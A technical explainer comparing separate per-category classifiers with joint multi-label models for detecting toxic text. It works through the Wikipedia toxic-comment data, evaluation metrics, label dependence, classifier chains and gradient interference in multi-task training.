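# Separate detectors for each harm category or one multi-label model: two designs for detecting harmful text

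## The task and the two designs

Harmful-text detection is the automatic screening of written messages for content that a service forbids or that a person should review. Social media companies use it to sort comments for their moderators, and chatbot companies apply it to both users' messages and the model's replies. Most of these operators need to know what kind of harm a message contains. In their survey of machine learning models and datasets for multi-label hate speech classification, Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues (2025) point out that a platform's sanction can range from a warning to suspension depending on severity, and that police need to identify messages that signal an immediate threat. The system therefore has to report harm categories, such as insult, threat or identity hate (abuse aimed at a group, such as an ethnic or religious one).

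The two basic ways to build a detector for harmful text are to train a separate yes/no classifier for each harm category and run all of them on every text, or to train one model that scores all the categories at once.

The categories overlap, which makes the task harder. *Overlapping Toxic Sentiment Classification using Deep Neural Architectures* (Saeed, Shahzad and Kamiran) gives the example of a comment that opens with an obscene name for the reader and continues "i will kill you and wear your skin". Their model correctly labelled it as an insult, a threat and obscene.

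A *binary* classifier, which only decides between harmful and harmless, would catch this comment but not show that it contains a threat. A *multi-class* classifier assigns each text to exactly one of several classes, so it would report only one of the comment's three harms. That works when the classes exclude each other by definition. One well-known set of 24,783 tweets uses the classes "hate speech", "offensive but not hate speech" and "neither", and no tweet can be in two of them. Insults and threats can occur in the same text, so they call for *multi-label* classification, in which each category gets its own yes or no and a text may belong to several categories or none. In *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification* (2018), van Aken, Risch and colleagues found it remarkable that the great majority of earlier work had used the multi-class framing, since real comments often meet several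 criteria at once.

### How each design works

With K categories, each training text x has a label vector y = (y₁, …, y_K), where yₖ is 1 if the text belongs to category k and 0 otherwise. If the categories are insult, threat, obscene and identity hate, in that order, the comment above has the vector (1, 1, 1, 0).

**Per-category detectors** are K functions f₁(x), …, f_K(x), each with its own parameters. The technical name for this design is *binary relevance*. The engineer makes K copies of the training set. In copy k, every text with label k counts as a positive example and every other text counts as a negative one, however nasty it may be, so a plain insult is a negative example for the threat detector. Each detector then trains on its own copy. If it outputs a probability pₖ = fₖ(x), the usual loss for one text is the binary cross-entropy:

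Lₖ = −[yₖ log pₖ + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − pₖ)]

For a text that is a threat, the loss is about 0.1 if the detector's score is 0.9 and about 2.3 if the score is 0.1, so training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. When a new text arrives, all K detectors score it, and the system reports every category whose score exceeds a *threshold*, for example 0.5.

This approach does not require a neural network. Gunasekara and Nejadgholi (2018), in *A Review of Standard Text Classification Practices for Multi-label Toxicity Identification*, trained seven independent support vector machines, one for each of six kinds of toxicity and one for neutral comments. A support vector machine is an older kind of classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap.

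The **joint model** has one *encoder*, the part of a neural network that turns a text into a vector of numbers h. On top of it sit K small *heads*. Head k computes a raw score zₖ = wₖ·h + bₖ and passes it through the sigmoid function, pₖ = 1/(1 + e^(−zₖ)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the sum of the K cross-entropies:

L = L₁ + L₂ + … + L_K

The two designs are equivalent if the engineer freezes the encoder and trains only the heads. No two terms of the summed loss then share a parameter, so minimising the sum is the same as minimising each term alone, and the joint model amounts to K separate logistic regressions on the same fixed features. The designs differ when training also changes the encoder. In the joint model, errors in every category then affect the same encoder parameters, and an adjustment that improves the score for obscenity may improve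 or worsen the score for threats. With separate detectors, training on one category can neither improve nor worsen the score for another.

The choice of sigmoid matters because a comment can belong to several categories at once. Multi-class models normally end in a *softmax*, which divides e^(zₖ) by the sum of these exponentials over all K categories, so that the scores add up to one. Suppose there are six categories, and a comment has a raw score of 3 for insult, threat and obscene and −3 for the other three. Sigmoids turn these into about 0.95 for each of the first three and 0.05 for each of the others. A softmax gives the first three 0.33 each, so a threshold of 0.5 flags nothing. A softmax also depends only on the differences between raw scores, so it gives each category 0.17 whether all the raw scores are −3 or all are 3.

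Authors do not always describe this step accurately. In *Detecting Toxic Content Online and the Effect of Training Data*, Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2019) write that their networks end in a softmax and assign every class with a probability above 0.5. Over six labels, that rule could assign at most one label per comment. But the recall figures for their best network, in the three largest categories alone, imply about 27,000 correct labels on 16,225 comments. Either the softmax ran over combinations of labels (the *label power-set* method, which the same paper used for its support vector machine) or the network used sigmoids instead.

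Some people call a set of per-category detectors an ensemble, but the word more commonly means several models that all do the same job, combined in the hope that their mistakes cancel out. Van Aken and colleagues built an ensemble of this second kind from twelve models, each of which scored all six categories of a Wikipedia dataset, and trained a further model to choose which of the twelve to rely on for each comment. The best single model had an F1 (a combined measure of missed texts and false alarms) of 0.783, and the ensemble reached 0.791. Per-category detectors can't correct each other's mistakes in this way, because each one looks for a different kind of harm. An engineer can use averaging with either design, for example by averaging five threat detectors or five joint models, so a gain from averaging is not evidence for either design.

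### The Wikipedia comment data

Much of the research on this question uses one dataset of comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, released it in December 2017 for a contest on Kaggle. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 159,571 training comments and 63,978 scored test comments. In the Hugging Face copy, each record contains the comment's text followed by six fields that hold 0 or 1.

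Human raters labeled the comments. Jigsaw described a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave the discussion, but according to van Aken and colleagues it never published official definitions of the six classes. The training counts below come from *Kaggle Toxic Classification EDA*, a Korean-language notebook that tabulates the file, and match those of Zhao and colleagues. The test counts are the totals that van Aken and colleagues give for both parts, minus the training counts. The *base rate* is the share of comments with the label.

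| Category | Training comments | Base rate | Test comments | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 15,294 | 9.58% | 6,090 | 9.52% |
| Obscene | 8,449 | 5.29% | 3,691 | 5.77% |
| Insult | 7,877 | 4.94% | 3,427 | 5.36% |
| Severe toxic | 1,595 | 1.00% | 367 | 0.57% |
| Identity hate | 1,405 | 0.88% | 712 | 1.11% |
| Threat | 478 | 0.30% | 211 | 0.33% |
| No label | 143,346 | 89.83% | 57,735 | 90.24% |

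Toxic comments are 32 times as common as threats. Base rates also differ between the training and test data. Severe toxicity is just over half as common in the test data, so a threshold tuned on one set may not suit the other.

The 16,225 training comments with at least one label carry 35,098 labels, an average of 2.2 each. All 1,595 severely toxic comments are also labelled toxic. So are most comments in the other categories, though 931 comments have another label but not "toxic". Zhao and colleagues found three pairs of categories with a correlation of at least 0.5: toxic with obscene, toxic with insult, and insult with obscene, the highest at 0.74. Given the counts in the table, a correlation of 0.74 implies that roughly 6,100 comments are both insulting and obscene, more than three quarters of all the insults. Part of that correlation comes from the many harmless comments that carry neither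 label. Among the flagged comments alone, it is about 0.5.

These base rates describe one website and one way of sampling it. *Hate, Obscenity, and Insults* (2021), a study of YouTube comments that children may see, used nearly the same categories on 5,958 hand-labelled comments and found 550 threats, or 9%. Its threat labels also covered comments that implied a threat without using profanity. A threat detector tuned to one of these datasets would face quite different conditions in the other.

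### Measuring the result

Comparing the designs requires several metrics, because a model can perform very well on one and very badly on another. The table below covers four texts and three categories, and each cell gives the true label followed by the model's score.

| Text | Insult | Threat | Obscene |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 / 0.9 | 1 / 0.4 | 1 / 0.8 |
| B | 0 / 0.6 | 0 / 0.7 | 1 / 0.9 |
| C | 1 / 0.8 | 0 / 0.1 | 0 / 0.3 |
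| D | 0 / 0.2 | 0 / 0.2 | 0 / 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model makes three mistakes. It misses the threat in A, and it wrongly flags B as an insult and as a threat.

*Precision* is the share of flagged texts that belong to the category, and *recall* is the share of texts in the category that the model flagged. For insult, the model flags A, B and C, but only A and C are insults, so precision is 2/3 and recall is 1. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts correct flags, FP false alarms and FN misses. For insult, F1 is 4/5, or 0.8.

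*ROC-AUC* and *AUPRC* need no threshold because they depend only on how the scores rank the texts. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. In the threat column, the only positive text, A, scores higher than C and D but lower than B, so ROC-AUC is 2/3. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each positive text in the ranking. For threat, A ranks second, behind a negative text, so AUPRC is 1/2.

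| Metric | Insult | Threat | Obscene | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.67 | 0 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Recall | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| F1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| ROC-AUC | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.89 |
| AUPRC | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 |

The mean of the F1 row, 0.60, is the *macro-F1*, which gives every category equal weight. *Micro-F1* is calculated from all twelve decisions pooled together. These include four correct flags, two false alarms and one miss, so micro-F1 is 8/11, or 0.73. The total failure on threats lowers micro-F1 much less than macro-F1.

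On the Wikipedia data the gap matters more, because toxic, obscene and insult make up 90% of all labels and threat makes up only 1.4%. A model could miss every threat and hardly lower its micro-F1. Zhao and colleagues' best network had a micro-F1 of 85.8%, but the unweighted mean of its six F1 scores was 77.8%. Both would probably have been lower on real traffic, since these experiments left out the harmless comments.

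*Hamming loss* is the share of individual decisions that are wrong, here 3 of 12, or 0.25. *Subset accuracy*, also called exact-match accuracy, is the share of texts whose labels are all right. Only C and D qualify, so it is 0.5. Both measures are misleading when most texts are harmless. A program that never flags anything would have a subset accuracy of 90% and a Hamming loss of 0.04 on the Wikipedia test set. Saeed and colleagues raise the same problem with accuracy. Their simplest network never predicted severe toxicity, threats or identity hate, yet its accuracy was almost equal to that of their other four models.

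ROC-AUC can be high even when most flagged comments are false alarms. Bäumler and colleagues cite one team's finding that it was the only metric, of those the team computed, that imbalanced data did not affect. They count this as an advantage, but it can be a drawback for someone who has to read the flagged comments. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the 211 threats in the test set and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. On a ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate, that result looks excellent, but the moderator receives about 190 real threats and 640 false alarms, a precision of 23%. Low precision reduces AUPRC but barely affects ROC-AUC. The twelve-model ensemble of van Aken and colleagues had a ROC-AUC of 0.983 and a macro-F1 of 0.791.

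F1 also depends on where the thresholds are set. In the toy table, the insult scores rank the texts perfectly, and their F1 is only 0.8 because the threshold is badly placed. Moving the insult threshold to 0.7 and the threat threshold to 0.3 raises macro-F1 from 0.60 to 0.89 without changing the model. Van Aken and colleagues searched for a separate threshold for each category before they computed F1. A comparison is unfair if it tunes the thresholds for one design and leaves the other's at 0.5.

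### What researchers have chosen

Bäumler and colleagues surveyed 24 papers that present models for multi-label hate-speech classification in English. Eighteen used joint models, which the survey calls direct multi-label classification, seven used binary relevance, and four used label power-sets. Some papers used more than one approach. The survey's objections to binary relevance are that it ignores correlations between labels and requires a lot of computation. Its advantages are that it is simple and that each detector can be trained on any yes/no dataset that matches its category, which helps because most hate-speech datasets are binary or multi-class. The YouTube study is one of the seven that used binary relevance, and it took most of its harmless examples from the Wikipedia comments.

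The count of eighteen to seven is weak evidence that the joint design works better. At least nine of the 24 papers used the Wikipedia data, and the contest instructions, reproduced in the GitHub project *toxic comment classification*, called for a "multi-headed model". Many researchers began with the joint design because the task specified it. The survey also included only papers that framed the problem as multi-label, so it missed teams that built a good detector for one kind of abuse. Its literature search ended in May 2024, and none of the 24 papers used a large model such as GPT-4.

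Few papers have tried both designs. The survey lists both joint models and binary relevance for only two, one on news comments, political tweets and the Wikipedia data, and the other on 23 categories of sexism. This may be a slight undercount, because the survey lists Gunasekara and Nejadgholi's paper only under joint models, although that paper also tests the seven separate support vector machines. Those reached a ROC-AUC of 0.978 at best, compared with 0.984 for the joint networks. But the networks also processed the words in order, while the support vector machines used only an average of word vectors, so the paper doesn't show how much of the difference, if any, came from training the categories together.

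## When knowing one category helps predict another

Most of the obscene comments in the Wikipedia data are also insults, so someone who knew only that a comment was obscene could reasonably guess that it was also an insult. Bäumler and colleagues repeat the common objection that per-category detectors ignore such correlations. But a detector receives the whole text as input, and the label "obscene" may add no further information.

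### Two kinds of dependence

Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues (2012), in *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification*, distinguish two kinds of label dependence that are conflated in the objection. Labels are *marginally dependent* if they are correlated across the collection of texts, meaning P(y₁, y₂) differs from P(y₁)·P(y₂). They are *conditionally dependent* if they remain correlated once the text x is known, meaning P(y₁, y₂ | x) differs from P(y₁ | x)·P(y₂ | x).

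Even a single known text has a probability of receiving each label, because raters disagree or lack context. One rater may take "somebody should shut you up" as banter and tick nothing, while a stricter one ticks both insult and threat. If strict raters tend to tick both boxes and lenient raters neither, the two labels are correlated even among identical copies of the comment.

Neither kind of dependence implies the other. In one of Dembczyński and colleagues' examples, the same formula sets the probability of both labels, and each label is then drawn independently. The labels are correlated overall because both tend to be 1 for the same inputs, but once the input is known, knowing one label doesn't help predict the other. In another example, the input is a single binary feature, and the two labels always agree when it is 0 and always differ when it is 1. These patterns cancel out over the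 whole dataset, so the labels look independent, but anyone who knows the input and one label can work out the other.

Many of the same swear words make a comment both obscene and insulting, and a separate detector for either category can learn those words. The strong correlation between insult and obscene is therefore not evidence of conditional dependence. Conditional dependence is also harder to measure. *Multi-label Classification using Labels as Hidden Nodes* (2015) points out that the naive method needs a classifier for every pair of labels, or 15 for six categories. *Learning Interpretable Rules for Multi-label Classification* (2018) cites evaluations that found marginal dependence between pairs of labels more often than conditional dependence, and in which modelling marginal dependence improved accuracy more.

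### What Hamming loss and subset accuracy require

Suppose a text has a 0.4 probability of being neither an insult nor a threat, 0.3 of being only an insult, and 0.3 of being both. *Bayes Optimal Multilabel Classification via Probabilistic Classifier Chains* (Dembczyński, Cheng and Hüllermeier, 2010) uses these numbers for two unnamed labels. The probability of an insult is 0.6 and that of a threat is 0.3. The labels are conditionally dependent because the probability of a threat is 0.5 if the text is an insult and zero if it is not.

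| Answer | Chance of being wholly right | Expected Hamming loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Insult only | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Insult and threat | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Threat only | 0 | 0.65 |

Ideal separate detectors would output 0.6 for insult and 0.3 for threat. With a threshold of 0.5, they would predict "insult only", which has an expected Hamming loss of (0.4 + 0.3)/2 = 0.35, the lowest in the table. Hamming loss averages the mistakes in each category, so the best strategy is to make each decision as likely to be right as possible, which requires only that category's own probability. That probability is also enough for any other measure that scores each category alone and then averages the scores, including macro-F1 and mean ROC-AUC, although F1 may need thresholds other than 0.5. Ideal separate detectors therefore lose nothing on these measures by ignoring the correlations between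 categories.

Subset accuracy, by contrast, gives credit only when every label is right, so the best answer is the most likely combination. Here that is "neither", which has a probability of 40%. The scores 0.6 and 0.3 aren't enough to find it. Treating the labels as independent gives "insult only" a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and "neither" only 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so it wrongly favors "insult only". Finding the right answer requires the *joint distribution*, the probability of each combination of labels.

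Dembczyński and colleagues proved that the same answer is best under both measures if the labels are conditionally independent, or if the most likely combination has a probability of at least 0.5. Most Wikipedia comments are probably clearly harmless, so "no label" will usually have a probability that high, and the best answers should differ only on ambiguous comments. In the worst case, deciding each label separately lowers subset accuracy by almost 0.5. Choosing the most likely combination can raise Hamming loss by almost (K − 2)/(K + 2), where K is the number of categories and is more than three. For six categories, that bound is 0.5. In the example above, each difference is 0.1.

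In their 2010 paper, Dembczyński and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial examples with three strongly dependent labels. Separate logistic regressions got 39.2% of individual labels wrong (a Hamming loss of 0.392), which matched the theoretical optimum, but they got all three labels right for only 26% of the examples. A method that estimated the labels' joint distribution had the same Hamming loss but got all three right for 39%. On a second dataset with conditionally independent labels, the two methods were almost equal on both measures.

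### Why an ordinary joint model has the same limit

A joint model with sigmoid heads does not model conditional dependence either. Each category's cross-entropy is lowest when the score equals that category's own probability, so a perfectly trained joint model would output 0.6 and 0.3 for the example text, as perfect separate detectors would. No head receives another head's output, so the model cannot represent that this text can be a threat only if it is also an insult. *Learning label-label correlations in Extreme Multi-label Classification via Label Features* (2024), which deals with systems that choose from very large sets of labels, calls models with one independent output per label "fundamentally incapable" of representing conditional dependence.

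The objection therefore applies to most joint models in hate-speech research as much as to separate detectors. If one of these joint models does better than separate detectors, the gain must come from the features its categories share.

*Label Mask for Multi-Label Text Classification* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a more direct attempt to teach a model the relations between labels. The method starts from BERT, a language model pretrained to fill in missing words, and puts one slot per label in front of each comment. In training, the model learned to predict hidden labels from the comment and most of its true labels. In a test on only the flagged Wikipedia comments, exact matches rose from 52.67% with plain BERT to 53.53%, and Hamming loss fell from 0.1043 to 0.1041. The rise in exact matches is about 42 comments out of 4,868, which could easily be chance. When the method classifies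 a new comment, it hides every label and then applies a threshold of 0.5 to each sigmoid separately. One predicted label therefore can't influence another, so the experiment doesn't show what a model of the joint distribution would gain on toxic comments.

### Classifier chains

A *classifier chain* does let one decision influence the next. It has one classifier per category, as in binary relevance, but each classifier also receives the labels of the categories before it. If the order is insult, threat, obscene, the procedure is as follows:

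1. Train the insult classifier on the text alone.
2. Train the threat classifier on the text plus the true insult label, 0 or 1.
3. Train the obscenity classifier on the text plus the true insult and threat labels.
4. For a new text, run the classifiers in the same order, and pass each one's decision to those that follow.

The chain follows the product rule of probability, P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂), which holds whether or not the labels are dependent. The order of the labels matters in practice because an ordinary chain fixes each label before predicting the next, although in theory every order gives the same product.

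If the chain starts with insult for the example text, it predicts yes, because the probability of an insult is 0.6. The probability of a threat given an insult is 0.5, a tie, so the chain ends with either "insult only" or both labels, each of which has a probability of 0.3. If the chain starts with threat, it predicts no, because the probability of a threat is 0.3. The probability of an insult given no threat is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, so the chain predicts no again and ends with "neither", the most likely combination.

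Even with accurate probabilities, this step-by-step method is certain to find the most likely combination only if that combination has a probability above 0.5. Dembczyński and colleagues therefore proposed the *probabilistic classifier chain*, which computes the probability of every combination and chooses the best one for the evaluation measure in use. Six categories have only 64 combinations, but the number doubles with each new category, and the 2010 paper puts the practical limit at about 15.

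Chains are also prone to *error propagation*. Senge, del Coz and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Rectifying Classifier Chains for Multi-Label Classification*, trace this to the fact that each classifier trains on the true earlier labels but receives predicted ones in use. If every classifier errs independently with probability ε, the chance that classifier j receives only correct labels is (1 − ε)^(j−1). With ε = 0.05, the sixth classifier receives at least one wrong label for 23% of texts. Error propagation is worse when the labels are strongly dependent, because later classifiers then rely more heavily on the earlier labels.

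Senge and colleagues trained chains in 500 random orders on three standard datasets and compared the error at each position with that of separate classifiers. On two datasets, the chains did worse from the start, and the gap grew towards the end. On the third, they did better in the early positions and worse in the later ones. Senge and colleagues suggest putting easy categories first. An engineer could also train several chains in random orders and combine their predictions by voting. *Classifier Chains* (Read, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2019) describes this as one of the earliest remedies. Trying every order takes a lot of computation, since six categories can be arranged in 720 ways.

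Language models that write out labels one after another behave much like chains, because each new label depends on the ones already written. In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 models tend to put nearly all the probability on one label at each step, even when they go on to write others. In *Training LLMs Beyond Next Token Prediction*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained language models on the four most frequent labels of a toxic-comment dataset in all 24 possible orders. Qwen2.5-3B predicted 78.9% of individual labels correctly with the best order and 71.0% with the reverse of the default order. For GPT-2, an older model, the best order was only 0.6 points better than the default. Five models had four different best orders between them, so these results don't point to one order that engineers should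 use. Picking the best of 24 results also exaggerates the benefit.

Chains often beat separate classifiers even on Hamming loss, where modelling dependence should in theory bring no gain. Read and colleagues explain this by saying that the earlier labels act as extra features. Suppose a label is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. No linear classifier can compute this from the two inputs alone, but one can if it also receives an earlier label that is 1 when at least one input is on. The chain makes a weak classifier stronger, so Read and colleagues expect chains to help less when the individual classifiers are already powerful. A neural network, for example, could learn the same intermediate feature without a chain.

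### Label power-sets

The *label power-set* method treats every combination of labels as a separate class and trains one multi-class model to choose among them. For the example text, the classes would include "neither", "insult only" and "insult and threat", with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The model would choose "neither", the most probable combination, so the method directly targets subset accuracy. If the probabilities are good, adding those of all classes that contain an insult gives 0.6, the probability of an insult used to minimize Hamming loss.

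Treating each combination of categories as its own class can create too many classes, up to 2^K for K categories, or 64 for six. In the Wikipedia training data, every severely toxic comment is also labeled toxic, which rules out 16 of the 64. Half of the remaining 48 include a threat. If all 24 of those occurred, the 478 threats in the data would average only about 20 per class. Most implementations also give zero probability to any combination missing from the training data, so they can never predict a new one.

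Dembczyński and colleagues compared the methods on several standard datasets. The results below are for predicting six moods in songs and 14 functions of yeast genes, with logistic regression as the underlying classifier.

| Method | Songs: Hamming loss | Songs: exact matches | Genes: Hamming loss | Genes: exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 0.207 | 22.3% | 0.198 | 15.9% |
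| Classifier chain | 0.224 | 23.8% | 0.214 | 21.0% |
| Label power-set | 0.213 | 34.7% | 0.210 | 24.9% |

Separate classifiers have the lowest Hamming loss on both datasets, and the power-set has the most exact matches. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the power-set combined many linear classifiers into a more flexible one. But when the team replaced logistic regression with a non-linear method, the power-set still had about ten points more exact matches on the songs. On a dataset of photographs, the power-set's advantage in Hamming loss disappeared once the separate classifiers were non-linear too. None of these datasets contains harmful text, and the survey by Bäumler and colleagues lists no classifier chains among its 24 hate-speech papers.

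### Matching the measure to the moderation decision

If a platform sends threats to one specialist team and identity hate to another, each team needs a good decision about its own category. The total loss is the sum of the losses for each category, as in Hamming loss, so a separate probability for each category is enough. These probabilities are also enough to rank the categories by likelihood for a moderator. Dembczyński and colleagues proved that sorting by each category's probability minimises the expected number of pairs of categories in the wrong order.

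Removing a comment for any violation requires the probability that at least one label applies. For the example text, this is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A system built for subset accuracy would predict "neither" and leave the comment up, although it probably breaks a rule. Separate detectors would catch this comment but can miss others. If three harms each have a probability of 0.3 and never occur together, the chance of a violation is 0.9, yet no detector reaches 0.5. The simplest solution is to train one more yes/no output for "any violation", which is an ordinary binary task. The Wikipedia label "toxic" comes close to this, though it doesn't cover every flagged comment. An extra output also works for a rule that escalates only comments with two particular harms. In the example, an insult and a threat occur together with probability 0.3, while multiplying the separate scores gives 0.18.

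Subset accuracy suits reports that are useful only if the whole set of labels is correct. Bäumler and colleagues note that several provisions of German criminal law can apply to the same hateful post, so a system might have to list all of them for a prosecutor. Here a probabilistic chain or a power-set has an advantage over independent scores, if there are enough examples of each combination. But subset accuracy gives a list with one wrong entry the same score as a list with every entry wrong. If a person will check and correct the list, Hamming loss better reflects the work involved because it counts each wrong label.

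## Shared models: what categories gain and lose by training together

In an ordinary joint model, whatever the categories gain or lose by training together comes from the encoder they share.

### How sharing can help a rare category

The Wikipedia training data contains only 478 threats. A separate threat detector learns from these and from 159,093 other comments, all labeled "not a threat". A joint model trains on the same comments with six labels each. To predict insults and obscenity, its encoder has to learn features such as hostile tone, disguised swear words and whether a remark is aimed at the reader. The threat head can then use these features without learning them from 478 examples. Most encoders are now pretrained on large amounts of text, so a separate detector also starts with many useful features, and sharing helps less.

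Sharing can also act as *regularisation*, meaning that it discourages a model from fitting accidental patterns in its training data. An encoder that serves several categories has less freedom to fit the quirks of one. Sharing does not remove the problem, though. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a joint OpenAI model with eight categories that sometimes flagged the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hateful. Of the 21 training texts that contained the phrase, 17 were undesired.

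How much a category can gain depends on how much the harms have in common. In *Calling the Bluff*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on four of five types of chat dialogue (pornography, gambling, violence, suicide and other illegal activity) and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each type in turn. F1 ranged from 0.79 for other illegal activity to 0.93 for suicide, always lower than when training included the tested type. These scores are less impressive than they look because about 60% of all the dialogues are harmful. If the model only had to separate harmful from harmless, flagging every dialogue would give an F1 of about 0.75.

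*A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026) also found only partial transfer. Models that detected harmful Polish well in general did not necessarily detect misogyny well. A model with broader safety training transferred better, but a model trained on the misogyny data itself performed best.

### How sharing causes interference

Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka (2026), in *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning*, define the gain from joint training as the relative fall in a task's test loss:

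gain = (loss when trained alone − loss when trained jointly) / loss when trained alone

If the threat loss is 0.020 in a separate model and 0.018 in a joint model, the gain is 10%. A negative gain is *interference*, usually called negative transfer in research on *multi-task learning* (training one model for several tasks).

Interference can arise from the way training adjusts the encoder. The gradient of a category's loss is a vector that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters θ a small step the opposite way. The joint loss is a sum over categories, and so is its gradient:

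g = g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K, and θ changes by −ηg

Here gₖ is the gradient of category k's loss, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. To a first approximation, the step lowers category k's loss by η(gₖ·g).

Suppose the encoder has two parameters, and the gradients are (2, 1) for insult and (−2, 1) for threat. The first components cancel, so the sum is (0, 2) and only the second parameter moves. Each loss falls by 2η, compared with 5η if that category were training alone.

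Now suppose the insult gradient is four times as long, (8, 4), so the sum is (6, 5). The insult loss falls by 68η, close to the 80η drop from training on insults alone, but the threat loss rises by 7η, so this step makes the encoder worse at detecting threats.

Frequent categories tend to produce larger gradients. In the Wikipedia data, a random batch of 32 comments averages about three toxic comments, but 91% of batches contain no threats. Once the model has learned to give ordinary comments a low threat score, most batches without threats produce very little gradient for the threat category.

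*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) calls two gradients conflicting if their cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of their lengths, is negative. The cosine similarity is −0.6 in both examples. The paper's remedy, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that points against the other. In the second example this leaves (3.2, 6.4) for insult and (−0.8, 1.6) for threat. Updating the model with their sum, (2.4, 8), lowers the insult loss by 51.2η and the threat loss by 3.2η. *Graph Coloring for Multi-Task Learning* (2025) instead proposes updating conflicting tasks in separate steps.

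Interference can also occur without opposed gradients. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) trained models to predict the hardness and electrical resistivity of alloys, with far more data on resistivity. As the resistivity data grew from 1,000 to 5,000 samples, the share of variation in hardness that the model explained rose from 83% to 87%. With 25,000 samples, 31 times the amount of hardness data, the share fell to 76%. Yet the two tasks' gradients were, on average, almost exactly perpendicular rather than opposed. In computer vision, *Simplifying Multi-Task Architectures Through Task-Specific Normalization* (2025) found that reducing gradient conflict did not guarantee better results.

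Gradient comparisons can mislead in another way when each category has its own dataset. Bäumler and colleagues found that five of the 24 hate-speech papers they reviewed used multi-task learning, which they say is attractive partly because one model can learn from several yes/no datasets, such as one on sexism and one on racism. But *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026), which studied properties of molecules, found that gradient similarity became a steadily worse guide to how tasks relate as fewer examples had labels for both tasks. If the sexism data comes from Twitter and the racism data from a news forum, dissimilar gradients may reflect differences between the websites rather than between the harms. The Wikipedia data avoids this problem because every comment has all six labels.

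Tasks trained together may interfere with each other even while their training losses fall. *HUMAID-NER* (2026) trained one model to classify tweets about disasters and to mark the names in them. Macro-F1 for classification on held-out tweets peaked at 0.748 after three passes through the data and fell to 0.734 by the fifteenth, while both training losses kept falling. The paper attributes this drop to interference from the name-marking task, but it did not compare the two tasks' gradients, and overfitting produces the same pattern.

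### Predicting which tasks help each other

The most direct way to find out which tasks should be trained together is to train every combination. *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (Standley, Zamir and colleagues, 2019) did this for five image tasks, including estimating depth, finding edges and predicting which way each surface faces.

In their small-network experiment, one network trained on all five tasks had a total loss 19% higher than five separate networks of the same size. But the five networks together use about five times the computation. Compared with five networks a fifth of the size, the joint network's total loss was 0.3% lower. A test of one joint model against six full-size detectors has the same problem, because any advantage the detectors show may come partly from their greater total capacity.

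Learning to predict surface directions helped every task it was paired with, but the surface predictions got 4.8% worse on average. Depth and surface direction both concern three-dimensional shape, yet training them together brought no benefit on average. With a larger network, joint training helped much more often, but how well a pair worked in the small network barely predicted how well it worked in the large one (a correlation of 0.08). By analogy, the strong correlation between the insult and obscene labels does not show that they should share an encoder, and a result for one encoder may not hold for another.

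Standley and colleagues also found that most tasks did worse when paired if only 5% of the data was used, contrary to the common belief that joint training helps most when data is scarce. The threat category is somewhat different, because their experiment cut the data for every task, while thre ​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​ats are scarce alongside thousands of insults.

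Six harm categories can form 63 groups, and each new category roughly doubles that number. To avoid training a model for every group, Ayman and colleagues train one joint model and measure how well each task's updates align with the gradients of the others. They treat this alignment as a rough estimate of the gains from training tasks together, since it misses non-linear interactions among tasks, and correct it with gains measured on a limited number of groups.

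### Separate heads on a shared encoder

An engineer can limit the sharing to the encoder by giving each category a larger head of its own. OpenAI's 2022 moderation model, described by Markov and colleagues, was a small GPT-type model that scored eight categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm, harassment, and severe forms of the first three. Each category had its own small network, or *MLP*, with 256 hidden units and one output. The team reports that this design avoided interference better than one deep MLP with eight outputs and had fewer parameters to train, but they give no figures for the comparison.

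The claim about interference is plausible. If eight outputs use the same hidden units, their gradients add up in those units as well as in the encoder. Separate heads remove the conflict in the hidden units but not in the encoder, which OpenAI also fine-tuned.

The eight heads save a substantial number of parameters only if the alternative has more than one shared hidden layer. If the encoder outputs 768 numbers (a common size, though the paper doesn't state OpenAI's), the heads have about 1.6 million weights. A single shared layer with 2,048 hidden units, as many as the eight heads have combined, would have almost the same number of weights. A second shared layer of that width would add 4.2 million.

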